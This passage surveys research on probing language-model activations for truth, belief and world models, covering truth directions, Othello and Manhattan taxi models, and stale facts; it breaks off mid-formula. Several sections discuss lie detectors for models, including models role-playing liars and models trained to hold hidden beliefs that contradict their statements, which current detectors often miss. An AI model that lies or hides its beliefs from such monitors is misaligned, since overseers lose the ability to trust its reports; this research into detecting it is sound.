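For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 short statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, about half of them true. They labeled true statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", 1 and false ones, such as "Rome is the name of a country", 0. They fed each statement to a language model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a probe to predict the label from those activations alone. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they tried five layers in each of two models. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so a probe that had only learned patterns specific to its training topics would fail.

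The simplest kind of probe is linear. It computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for statements with the label 1 and close to 0 for the rest. We can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, with the probe measuring how far along it a statement lies. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network instead, which can draw more complicated boundaries.

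Only the labels used to train the probe come from outside the model. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is labeled 1 because Tripoli is in Libya, and training on the same activations with different labels would have produced a different probe.

The probes did fairly well, but two philosophers suspected that they were detecting something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got last-layer accuracies from 72 percent for statements about animals to 97 percent for a new set about capitals. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Probes that had never trained on the scientific facts classified 81 to 83 percent of them correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 percent of the negated versions, where guessing would have given about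 50 percent. Training on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated versions only to between 53 and 60 percent.

The probes' scores on negated statements were not what we would expect if the probes tracked truth or if they simply ignored "not." A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated statement exactly when it was wrong about the original, so its accuracy would be roughly 18 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

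### Two directions

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded in 2023 with new datasets. They showed that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic could carry over to other topics. A probe trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained why in *Truth is Universal* (2024).

Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let p now be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activations for a statement as

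a ≈ μ + τg + τph,

where μ is the average for the topic, and g and h are two directions. Moving from false to true always means moving along g. It also means moving along h if the statement is affirmative, but against h if it contains "not."

So the step from false to true is 2(g + h) for affirmative statements and 2(g − h) for negated ones. A probe that has only had affirmative statements to learn from will roughly learn the direction g + h. How well it then separates negated statements depends on

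(g + h) · (g − h) = |g|² − |h|².

If g and h are equally long, this is zero, and the probe does no better than chance. If h is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, which could produce scores below chance. When the training data includes both affirmative and negated statements, the method can isolate g.

In LLaMA3-8B, g separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen true statement had a 98 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The direction also worked for German sentences and for sentences joined by "and" or "or," none of which Bürger and colleagues had used to find it. They found a similar pair of directions in several other models. A classifier based on the two directions was 94 percent accurate at detecting lies that a model itself had produced.

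This explains the failure under negation in terms of the geometry of the activations. The explanation still depends on facts about the world, which someone had to look up to set the values of τ.

### Role-play and other confounders

More recent tests have been less encouraging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist answers that the government filmed the 1969 Moon landing in Hollywood, though as an ordinary assistant it answers that the landing was real. The researchers ran eight earlier probes on the final dataset of 8,916 answers, along with a chat-adapted version of one probe.

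Most of the probes did well when each answer followed the instructions that had produced it. But a probe could do this by detecting only which character the instructions described. So the researchers also placed both the true and the false answer after the same instructions, which described a conspiracy theorist.

They then built tests that set truth against something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to say what 7 + 6 is and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)," which breaks the formatting rule, and the false one is "[11]," which follows it. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B include these:

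| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instructions | Both answers after the character's instructions | Truth against formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, with and without "not," stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
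| Similar facts, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the top row, which is based on work by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues, still worked during the role-play. But when following an instruction meant saying something false, the probe almost always ranked the false statement above the true one. Nearly all the other earlier probes did the same.

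The bottom row is the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score on the formatting test isn't surprising, because they chose training data in which obedience and truth conflict. The 0.976 is better evidence, since the probe's training data contained none of the characters, but that score may still depend on confounders nobody has thought of. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed every such test almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

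Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the model got wrong as an ordinary assistant, because they wanted to recover the answer it would give when it had no reason to lie, which they call its default belief. In the remaining data, the true answer and the assistant's default answer are the same for every question, so none of these scores can show which of the two a probe detects.

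In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026), who invented the probe of that name, tested it on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney checked for those beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models merely instructed to lie. A second model that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the check for hidden beliefs favored those that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Changing how a statement is presented may be enough to make probes unreliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied probes to transformed versions of their original statements, and argues that what the probes find depends on superficial resemblance.

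### True or widely believed

Even a probe that passed every test so far might not track truth. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, so they choose settled facts. Most people who have an opinion on a settled fact believe it, reference books print it, and anyone can check it online. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that properties such as "believed by most Westerners" will coincide with truth on any dataset researchers can use.

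Suppose 950 of 1,000 test statements are either true and widely believed or false and widely disbelieved, and that truth and common opinion diverge for the other 50. A probe that tracks common opinion perfectly will be right about truth 95 percent of the time, which looks like an excellent truth probe. On the 50 divergent statements it will be wrong every time. So a dataset that separates the two needs plenty of statements from the off-diagonal boxes here:

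| | Widely believed | Widely disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France. | In botany, a banana is a berry. |
| False | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. | Rome is the name of a country. |

Someone would have to survey people about the statements as well as check the facts. Even that wouldn't be enough, because many websites explain that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, so a probe could get that statement right by tracking what careful writers say. To separate truth from careful writing, we need statements that careful writers got wrong, and a model that learned from those writers is unlikely to get them right either. It is therefore hard to see how a probe could track truth rather than the best available text, except where the model can work out the answer itself, as it can with 7 + 6.

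A probe with only two outputs also must classify every statement as true or false, even those the model has no information about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) treat what a model retains from training as probabilistic and use a probe with more than two classes. Such a probe describes the model's state better, but it doesn't show whether that state tracks truth or reputation.

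### Intervening on activations

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers also intervene on the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false. Marks and Tegmark moved the activations along the candidate truth direction toward the "false" side and compared the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" before and after.

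If the researcher's change along a direction lowers the probability of "True" from 0.9 to 0.2, the direction affects the output. She can measure this effect without using any fact about Paris. She needs only the weights, the context, the change and the two probabilities, all of which a strict solipsist can accept. She does need a fact about the world to score the model's performance, because she has to know that "True" was the right answer. She also relied on such facts earlier, when she used labels about real cities to help choose the direction.

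The result doesn't show what the direction stands for, because a model that printed "True" for whatever was widely believed would respond to the change in the same way.

Interventions are easier to interpret for grammar than for belief, since changing a plural to a singular should change the verb. Herrmann and Levinstein note that we know what a model should do with a plural, but that it could do many things with a belief. For example, a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive both do better with accurate information, but they produce different sentences.

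### Naming features

Probes find only what someone went looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break activations down into parts without any labels. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum,

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where the d's are directions that stay the same for every text and the f's say how strongly each one is present. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalizes using many directions at once, so for any given text nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers call the directions features.

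Everything described so far is internal to the model. Someone then collects the passages for which one f is largest, reads them, and uses their own knowledge of English and San Francisco to choose a name such as "the Golden Gate Bridge." The passages would fit other names just as well, including "the words *Golden Gate*" or "text of the kind people write about a certain bridge." If adding the direction to the activations makes the model write about the bridge, that confirms a link between input and output passages of the same sort, a link that does not involve the bridge itself.

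Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside the model and for the thing it represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. Finding a direction and determining whether it represents a bridge or only facts about words are separate research tasks. A paper that calls both the direction and its content "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" makes it look as if finding the direction also established what it represents.

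The directions also depend on researchers' choices. An autoencoder may find one feature with some settings and several finer ones with others, an effect called feature splitting. One dictionary might have a single feature for the bridge, while a larger one might have separate features for the bridge in fog and the bridge in traffic reports. Williams and colleagues think there may be no uniquely correct way to divide a network, and that the best division depends on the purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. A solipsist can't attribute this problem to wide content, because researchers have to choose how to divide the internal states before they name any of them.

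### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a careful attempt to describe a network by the roles its internal parts play. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. Two diamonds and two smiling faces call for a yes because both pairs match. If a square replaces one of the diamonds, the answer is no, since only the faces still match.

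An obvious algorithm has two intermediate steps. It sets B₁ to 1 if the first two things are the same and to 0 otherwise, and sets B₂ the same way for the other two. It outputs yes if B₁ = B₂.

To test whether a network works this way, a researcher picks out the activations that she thinks play the part of B₂. She runs the network on two diamonds and two smiles, where the answer is yes. She also runs it on two diamonds, a smile and a frown, and copies the B₂ activations from that run into the first. If she has found B₂, the answer should change to no, although the input still shows two smiles. In general, she needs a translation τ from states of the network L to states of the algorithm H, and a translation ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other, such that

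τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, if she intervenes on the network and translates the result, she gets the same thing as if she had translated the intervention and run the algorithm.

In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on this task and found no set of individual neurons that matched B₁ or B₂. The algorithm fit once they rotated one layer's activation space so that each new axis mixed many neurons.

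The equation contains no term for faces. Geiger and colleagues say they assume the inputs and outputs already have content, and ask only what the steps in between represent. If the last two inputs stand for faces, B₂ means that the faces have the same expression, and if they stand for arrows, it means that the arrows point the same way. The internal role of B₂ makes it represent sameness, while the content of the inputs determines what is the same. This is close to Block's idea that what duplicates share determines a function from surroundings to reference, but here we can see how what B₂ represents changes with what the inputs stand for.

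The method has a serious difficulty. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if we allow any translation, then under mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The translations needed are so contorted that Sutter and colleagues could hardly find any in practice. But the proof shows that a perfect match is not enough to establish how a network works. Many researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a match by whether it predicts what the network does with new inputs. If the match is good, a network that can tell whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers should also be able to do so for a price in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues conclude that internal role, as their equation defines it, isn't enough for this kind of explanation, and that we also have to know how the system learns.

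Mistakes are also hard to explain in terms of internal role. Suppose a network treats one pair of different shapes as the same and gives the wrong answer. We could say that its B₂ misrepresented the pair. But we could also write a slightly odder algorithm that treats this pair as an exception, and the network would then fit it perfectly, with no mistake. To say that B₂ misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm to the one that fits the network more accurately. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler one may predict better, or that the larger system may treat the wrong answer as something to correct.

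### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief. Each comes in degrees.

- **Accuracy.** When researchers decode the state, the result should mostly be true, on topics where they would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result.
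- **Uniformity.** The same decoding should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state in working out what to print.

Accuracy depends on facts about the world, so checking it requires knowing, for example, where Paris is. Use concerns how a state affects the probabilities of tokens, which is internal to the model, as the interventions of Marks and Tegmark show. Checking coherence requires no knowledge of geography, but it does require understanding the sentences well enough to see that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" mean the same thing. Researchers can test coherence even on claims whose truth nobody knows. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a coherent state shouldn't mark both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as false. Uniformity is a fact about the model's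 geometry, but researchers need labels from several topics to check it.

In practice, evidence of use depends a little on facts outside the model, even though use looks like an internal matter. In one illustration, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. If a researcher pushes the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The switch is a change in the model's output, but it is a fact about rain that makes the newspaper the worse choice.

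A solipsist would ask whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given the text it has read, rather than whether they are accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this may be the better philosophy, because whoever controls the training text could, like Descartes's demon, give a model terrible beliefs. They also allow that reasonableness might suit a model trained on artificial data, whose beliefs could all be false. They still choose accuracy, partly because it is easier to test and partly because "True beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success." This makes the success argument part of their definition of belief, so it is unsurprising if beliefs that meet the definition support the claim that true representations explain success.

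### A world made of rules

The best-known success in this field involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own color. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still use a probe to determine from the model's activations which squares were empty, black or white. When they altered the activations so that a disc appeared to have changed color, the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

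Their probe had to be nonlinear, as Geiger and colleagues note. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white." Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then m × t is 1 exactly when the disc is black. The model stores m along a fixed direction, so a direction that indicates black on one turn indicates white on the next, and no single direction indicates black throughout the game. The word "not" flipped the direction h in the same way in the earlier example.

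Both descriptions are true of the same board, and nothing outside the model makes "mine" a better label than "black." Nanda and colleagues chose "mine" because of how the model's activations were arranged.

In Othello, however, the list of moves so far determines who holds each square. The model's state must therefore have the same truth value on Twin Earth, where a duplicate model receives the same list, whether the discs are plastic, drawn on a screen or absent. So it makes no difference here whether we call the state's content narrow or wide.

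"The city of Bhopal is in India" doesn't determine where Bhopal is, and "my sister Anna has moved" doesn't determine where Anna lives or which Anna is meant. The Othello result gives us good reason to think that training on sequences can produce an organized internal model of whatever generated them, if that helps to predict the next item. The same may be true of cities, since places that are close together tend to appear in similar sentences, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite strong evidence that language models represent spatial directions and colors. But we can't infer from the Othello result that the model's states will match the facts, because the rules of Othello guarantee the link between the moves and the board, while text about Bhopal is linked to Bhopal only through the people who wrote it.

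### The same text on other planets

We can test the published claims with a thought experiment that changes what the training text was about but keeps every activation and intervention result the same. Two other planets could have libraries that match ours letter for letter but are about different things. Training is a computation on text, so identical text and identical random choices would produce identical weights on all three planets.

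On Planet A, "Bhopal," "India" and "Golden Gate Bridge" refer to different places and a different bridge, but the writers are as reliable as ours. On Planet B, the names also refer to local things, but earlier writers made up the claims at random, so a statement that the library supports is no more likely to be true than one it contradicts.

| Claim about the model | Planet A | Planet B |
|---|---|---|
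| Moving the activations along g makes "True" more likely | survives | survives |
| The direction g separates what the library supports from what it contradicts | survives | survives |
| The direction g separates true statements from false ones | survives | fails |
| A feature represents the bridge in San Francisco | fails | fails |

The first two rows need only internal roles and a library, while the last needs wide content in the full sense. Surprisingly, the third row, "the model represents truth", depends only on whether the writers were reliable, not on what the text is about. It therefore still holds on Planet A, where every name refers to something else. On Planet B, a researcher who checked her labels against the facts would find that g did no better than chance, even though her model had exactly the same weights as ours.

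The role-play result, by contrast, would hold on every planet. On Planet B, von Klinski and colleagues would discard every question that the assistant got wrong, which would be about half of them. On the remaining questions, the true answer would again be the assistant's default answer, and their probe would score about as well as it does here. This confirms that their result is about the model's default belief. The claims about Othello would also hold on every planet, with another game in place of ours as long as its rules have the same structure.

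### Whether the labels are shorthand

A solipsist can reply that words like "true" are used only for convenience. If researchers called the statements labeled 1 "list one" and the others "list two," the training software would run exactly as before, and the resulting direction would have the same effects on the output. On this view, "truth direction" is what Egan calls a gloss, and it is harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

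But the words researchers use also determine which experiment they run next. A researcher with only two lists of strings would have no reason to put "Paris is not the capital of France" in one list rather than the other. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probe on negated sentences because they took seriously the idea that it was detecting truth, and adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value. Their criticism also shaped the datasets and interventions of Marks and Tegmark, as Williams and colleagues point out.

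The solipsist can still answer this example. In Block's account of internal role, the sentence FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL tends to prevent FELIX IS A CAT. Someone interested only in such relations would also expect a belief-like state to reverse under negation, and would have run the same test without considering any actual animal. The same is true of the formatting test, in which an instruction in the context conflicts with the model's usual answer to 7 + 6.

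The answer doesn't work for bananas and the Great Wall. To find out whether a probe tracks truth or common opinion, a researcher has to look for statements on which the two differ and check them against botany and optics. She can't work out where to look from relations among the model's states. "True" is harmless shorthand on a dataset where the model is always right, but it becomes misleading when an engineer uses a probe trained only on such a dataset to decide whether an answer is safe to give to a customer.

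## Predicting when a model's answers will be wrong

An engineer deciding whether to show a customer a model's answer wants a warning when the answer is false. She can record every activation before the answer goes out, but how much the record helps depends on the source of the error. It helps least when the facts have changed and the model is working exactly as it did when its answer was right.

### A fixed model in a changing world

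Suppose someone asks a model without web search who the mayor of a certain town is. The model answers "Ana Ruiz" with a confidence of 0.97, which is correct. A month later, Ruiz loses an election and her successor takes office. Someone asks the same question in the same words, and the model again answers "Ana Ruiz" with a confidence of 0.97. Its accuracy on this question has fallen from 1 to 0, and the squared error of its confidence has risen from (1 − 0.97)² = 0.0009 to (0 − 0.97)² = 0.9409.

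Measuring the model alone cannot show that its answer has become false. As in the screening-off argument, the weights and the context determine every such measurement, from a confidence score to a complete record of the activations, and the election changed neither. Any rule that uses these measurements to label the answer "right" or "wrong" will therefore give the same label before and after the election, and must be wrong in one of the two cases.

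Adding today's date to the context might make the model give a lower confidence after every scheduled election, but the date doesn't determine who won. The weights, the question and the date are the same in a world where Ruiz won and one where she lost, so the measurement is the same too. The engineer can use it to decide when to check an answer, but not to predict what the check will show.

She can do better by adding a plain fact about the world, namely how often mayors change. If a fraction h of them leave office each year, an answer that was right at the end of the model's training is still right t years later with probability

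(1 − h)ᵗ.

With h = 0.25 and t = 2, this is about 0.56. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) provides this kind of information for 4,031 questions, each labeled by how often its answer changes. The engineer also needs to know when the model's information ends. Companies publish a cutoff date, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real one may be a few months later.

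Inferring the date from the model's answers doesn't work well. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test with 18 recurring facts, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. The answers pointed to many different years, mostly well before the cutoff. A method based on the models' preferred verb tenses came within ten months of the cutoff.

### Outdated answers in practice

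Accuracy falls where the training text ends. *TiEBe* (2025) tested what models recall about notable events around the world. Their accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the models also refused to answer more often about the later period, so they had some internal signal that they were more likely to be wrong.

A more controlled test uses Vietnam's reform of July 1, 2025, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34 by merging 52 of them into 23 and leaving 11 unchanged. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses now belong to, using the unchanged provinces as controls. A model with no information about the reform can answer questions about merged and unchanged provinces alike from the old boundaries, and whether its answer is right depends on what the National Assembly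 did to that province.

At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform, meaning that they named the correct new province for at least half of the test addresses when the question mentioned it. Yet 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in response to at most 11 percent of plain questions. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised this share to as much as 100 percent. Of the 26 models that the researchers ran on their own machines, 25 rarely named the new province, however the question was phrased.

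An outdated answer can have two different explanations. If the model never learned of the change, its activations contain no trace of it. If the model learned both the old and new maps, a researcher can discover this without checking anything in Vietnam, by adding a date to the question and seeing whether the answer changes. A solipsist can fully explain that difference, and can also explain why the date's placement matters. With step-by-step reasoning off and today's date in the model's standing instructions, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the addresses. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen designed these last comparisons after seeing their main results and ran them once each on 80 addresses, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

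### A probe for outdated facts

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, report that a model's activations can be used to predict whether a fact has changed since the model's cutoff, which the mayor example seems to rule out. They collected 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organization or owns a company, with the dates on which each person or owner took over. For each of six models, they labeled a fact as changed if the answer was different after the model's cutoff, then trained a linear probe to predict that label from the model's activations. On facts not used in training, the probe's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's uncertainty, or on probes for correctness, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

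How could activations predict changes that happened after training? Some jobs change hands more often than others, and a probe can learn which. Suppose 100 of the facts concern coaches and 80 of those have changed, while another 100 concern company owners and only 10 of those have. Imagine a probe that gives every coach question a high score and every owner question a low one. Its AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random changed fact above a random unchanged one, counting ties as half:

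(80/90)(90/110) + ½[(80/90)(20/110) + (10/90)(90/110)] ≈ 0.85.

That is as good as some of the published scores, although this probe has no information about any particular change. Among coaches alone, it does no better than guessing.

The real probes may use subtler clues, such as how long someone had held the job. But if a club had kept its coach instead of firing him the year after the model's training ended, the same question would have produced the same activations and the same score. The probe's success depends on the labels, taken from an April 2026 database snapshot, and on new changes following the same pattern as the old ones. A model may well encode how likely a fact was to change, but the claim by Elbadry and colleagues that models encode whether a fact has changed since training can't be right as it stands.

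They also gave identical questions to pairs of models, one trained before a particular change and the other after it. The probe for the earlier model gave the higher score in at least 97.5 percent of comparisons. This shows that the scores depend on more than the question. But it doesn't show that the earlier model detected anything, because the later model could have learned about the change from its training text, and each model had its own probe.

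When the researchers removed a direction that separates outdated answers from correct ones, none of 300 answers from Llama 2 changed. Strengthening the direction made the outdated name less likely. They conclude that it reflects competition among the names a model has stored for a job rather than staleness itself. This fits the explanation based on rates of change, since a job that frequently changes hands leaves many names in the training text.

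### Signals that an answer will be wrong

Researchers have also looked for internal signals that predict errors in general. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study a model before its training as a chatbot. They found directions in its activations that separate names it can recall facts about, such as those of well-known athletes or films, from names it can't. Changing the finished chatbot's activations along these directions affected whether it declined to answer, so the chatbot was still using them.

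In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly. The probe used activations recorded just after the model read the question, before it began to answer. It also worked on other sets of factual questions, in three families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and it predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did. The probe's score tended to be low when a model answered "I don't know."

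Long reasoning makes a model's success harder to predict from its activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when a mid-sized OpenAI model reasoned at length, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76 from the same kind of activations. The activations still contained some of the information needed to predict success, but it no longer lay along a single direction.

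A researcher can also get a confidence from a model's output. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* describes one method, which shows the model a statement and asks whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, its confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Such confidences are calibrated if, among the answers with confidence q, a fraction q are right:

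P(right | confidence = q) = q.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about office-holders with a confidence of 0.97, and 970 of the answers are right at its training cutoff. Its confidence is then calibrated on these questions. If 30 percent of the correct answers become outdated over the next two years, only 679 are still right, or about 68 percent. The unchanged model still answers with a confidence of 0.97, so it is now badly overconfident.

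Published tests can easily miss this. *Shared Doubt* (2026), a study of confidence across languages, first removed questions such as "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" because the stored answers might have been out of date. This is a sensible way to keep the scoring fair, but it leaves out the cases where a fixed model's answers are most likely to become wrong because the world has changed.

Signals like these work because training connected a model's internal states to facts. The model will probably respond strongly to a footballer's name and identify her club correctly if thousands of accurate articles in its training text mention her, but will probably do neither if the text barely mentions her. Because the same text produces both the response and the correct answer, one is evidence of the other. Shea explains success by this kind of history, in which training favored states that matched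 the facts.

The evidence is only as good as that connection. If answers that come from an internal state s are right on a fraction π of occasions, the best verdict anyone can give from s alone is right on a fraction

max(π, 1 − π)

of them. If people ask about the mayor equally often before and after she leaves office, π is 0.5, and the verdict is no better than tossing a coin. The same limit applies when the whole library repeated a mistake, and when identical questions about Newcastle come from two countries. In each case, the internal state is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

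A model's uncertainty is a better sign of error when the model invents an answer than when it gives an outdated one. Elbadry and colleagues measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible first words. This measure, called entropy, is higher when the model is less certain. It averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for invented names. But the models gave 31 percent of the outdated answers with more confidence than the typical correct one.

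### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can fail even when the world hasn't changed since training and all its training examples were correct. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between intersections. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and directions such as "N NW NE E." They trained language models from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks.

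The models did well on the usual tests of whether they had learned the streets. Nearly 100 percent of the turns they predicted were legal, and a probe could usually recover the taxi's location from their activations. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues doubted that a model's legal turns were good evidence that it had a map. They imagined a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high, where a move is legal if its column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random will make legal moves more than 99 percent of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

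Their stricter test uses a simple fact about maps. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, exactly the same onward routes are open to both. For a place q on the map, let L(q) be the set of legal onward routes, and for a route s that leads there, let Lₘ(s) be the set that the model allows. A model recovers the map only if

Lₘ(s) = L(q)

for every place q and every route s that leads to it. The researchers checked how often a model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. The best model, which had trained on random walks, scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

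They also tried to draw the map the best model was using. They had it produce 6,400 trips and plotted them on Manhattan's intersections, drawing real streets wherever the directions allowed and adding false ones only when a route forced them to. The result included streets labeled northwest that pointed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they drew a second map from correct routes, with mistakes introduced at the model's own error rate. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so the number of mistakes alone didn't explain the first map's distortions.

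Then they introduced detours. At each step, with some fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The figures are the fractions of trips that stayed valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
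| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Even the model trained on random walks completed only 51 percent of its trips when the researchers forced it, 75 percent of the time, to take the legal turn it rated least likely. They concluded that its map was incoherent.

### Looking inside the taxi model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found a good map. They computed one direction per intersection by averaging the activations that occurred when a taxi was there. On new rides, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. At 99.4 percent of intersections, they also indicated all the legal turns and no others.

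The model used this map. In one test, the taxi was one move from its goal, and the researchers replaced the direction for its actual intersection with the direction for another intersection, also one move from the goal but on a different side. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so 8 percent of the time when the researchers substituted a random intersection. They also found a separate "compass" in the activations that pointed toward the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant goals.

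The errors came from how the model stored the map. It represents thousands of intersections as directions that lie mostly within a space of a few hundred dimensions, so many of them overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, noise can make another intersection's direction the strongest, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Often this does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. Long trips are riskier because the signal is weakest after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. This situation almost never occurred in training but was more common in the tests.

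This also changes how to interpret the onward-route test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that had failed the test. In every pair, the model's activations correctly represented both taxis at the same corner. The failures occurred because the later part of the trip took the model into unfamiliar conditions.

When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout each trip, the share of trips without illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. So poor localization explains an important part of the failure, but more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed with the stronger signal. The result also doesn't show that the other models had usable maps. In the one trained on shortest paths, the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of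 intersections, so that model may not have had one.

### Planetary orbits

A similar dispute followed an experiment in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions were almost perfect. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape before Isaac Newton explained what force produces them. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was more like Kepler or Newton.

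They trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. If it already used Newton's law, this should have been easy, since

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

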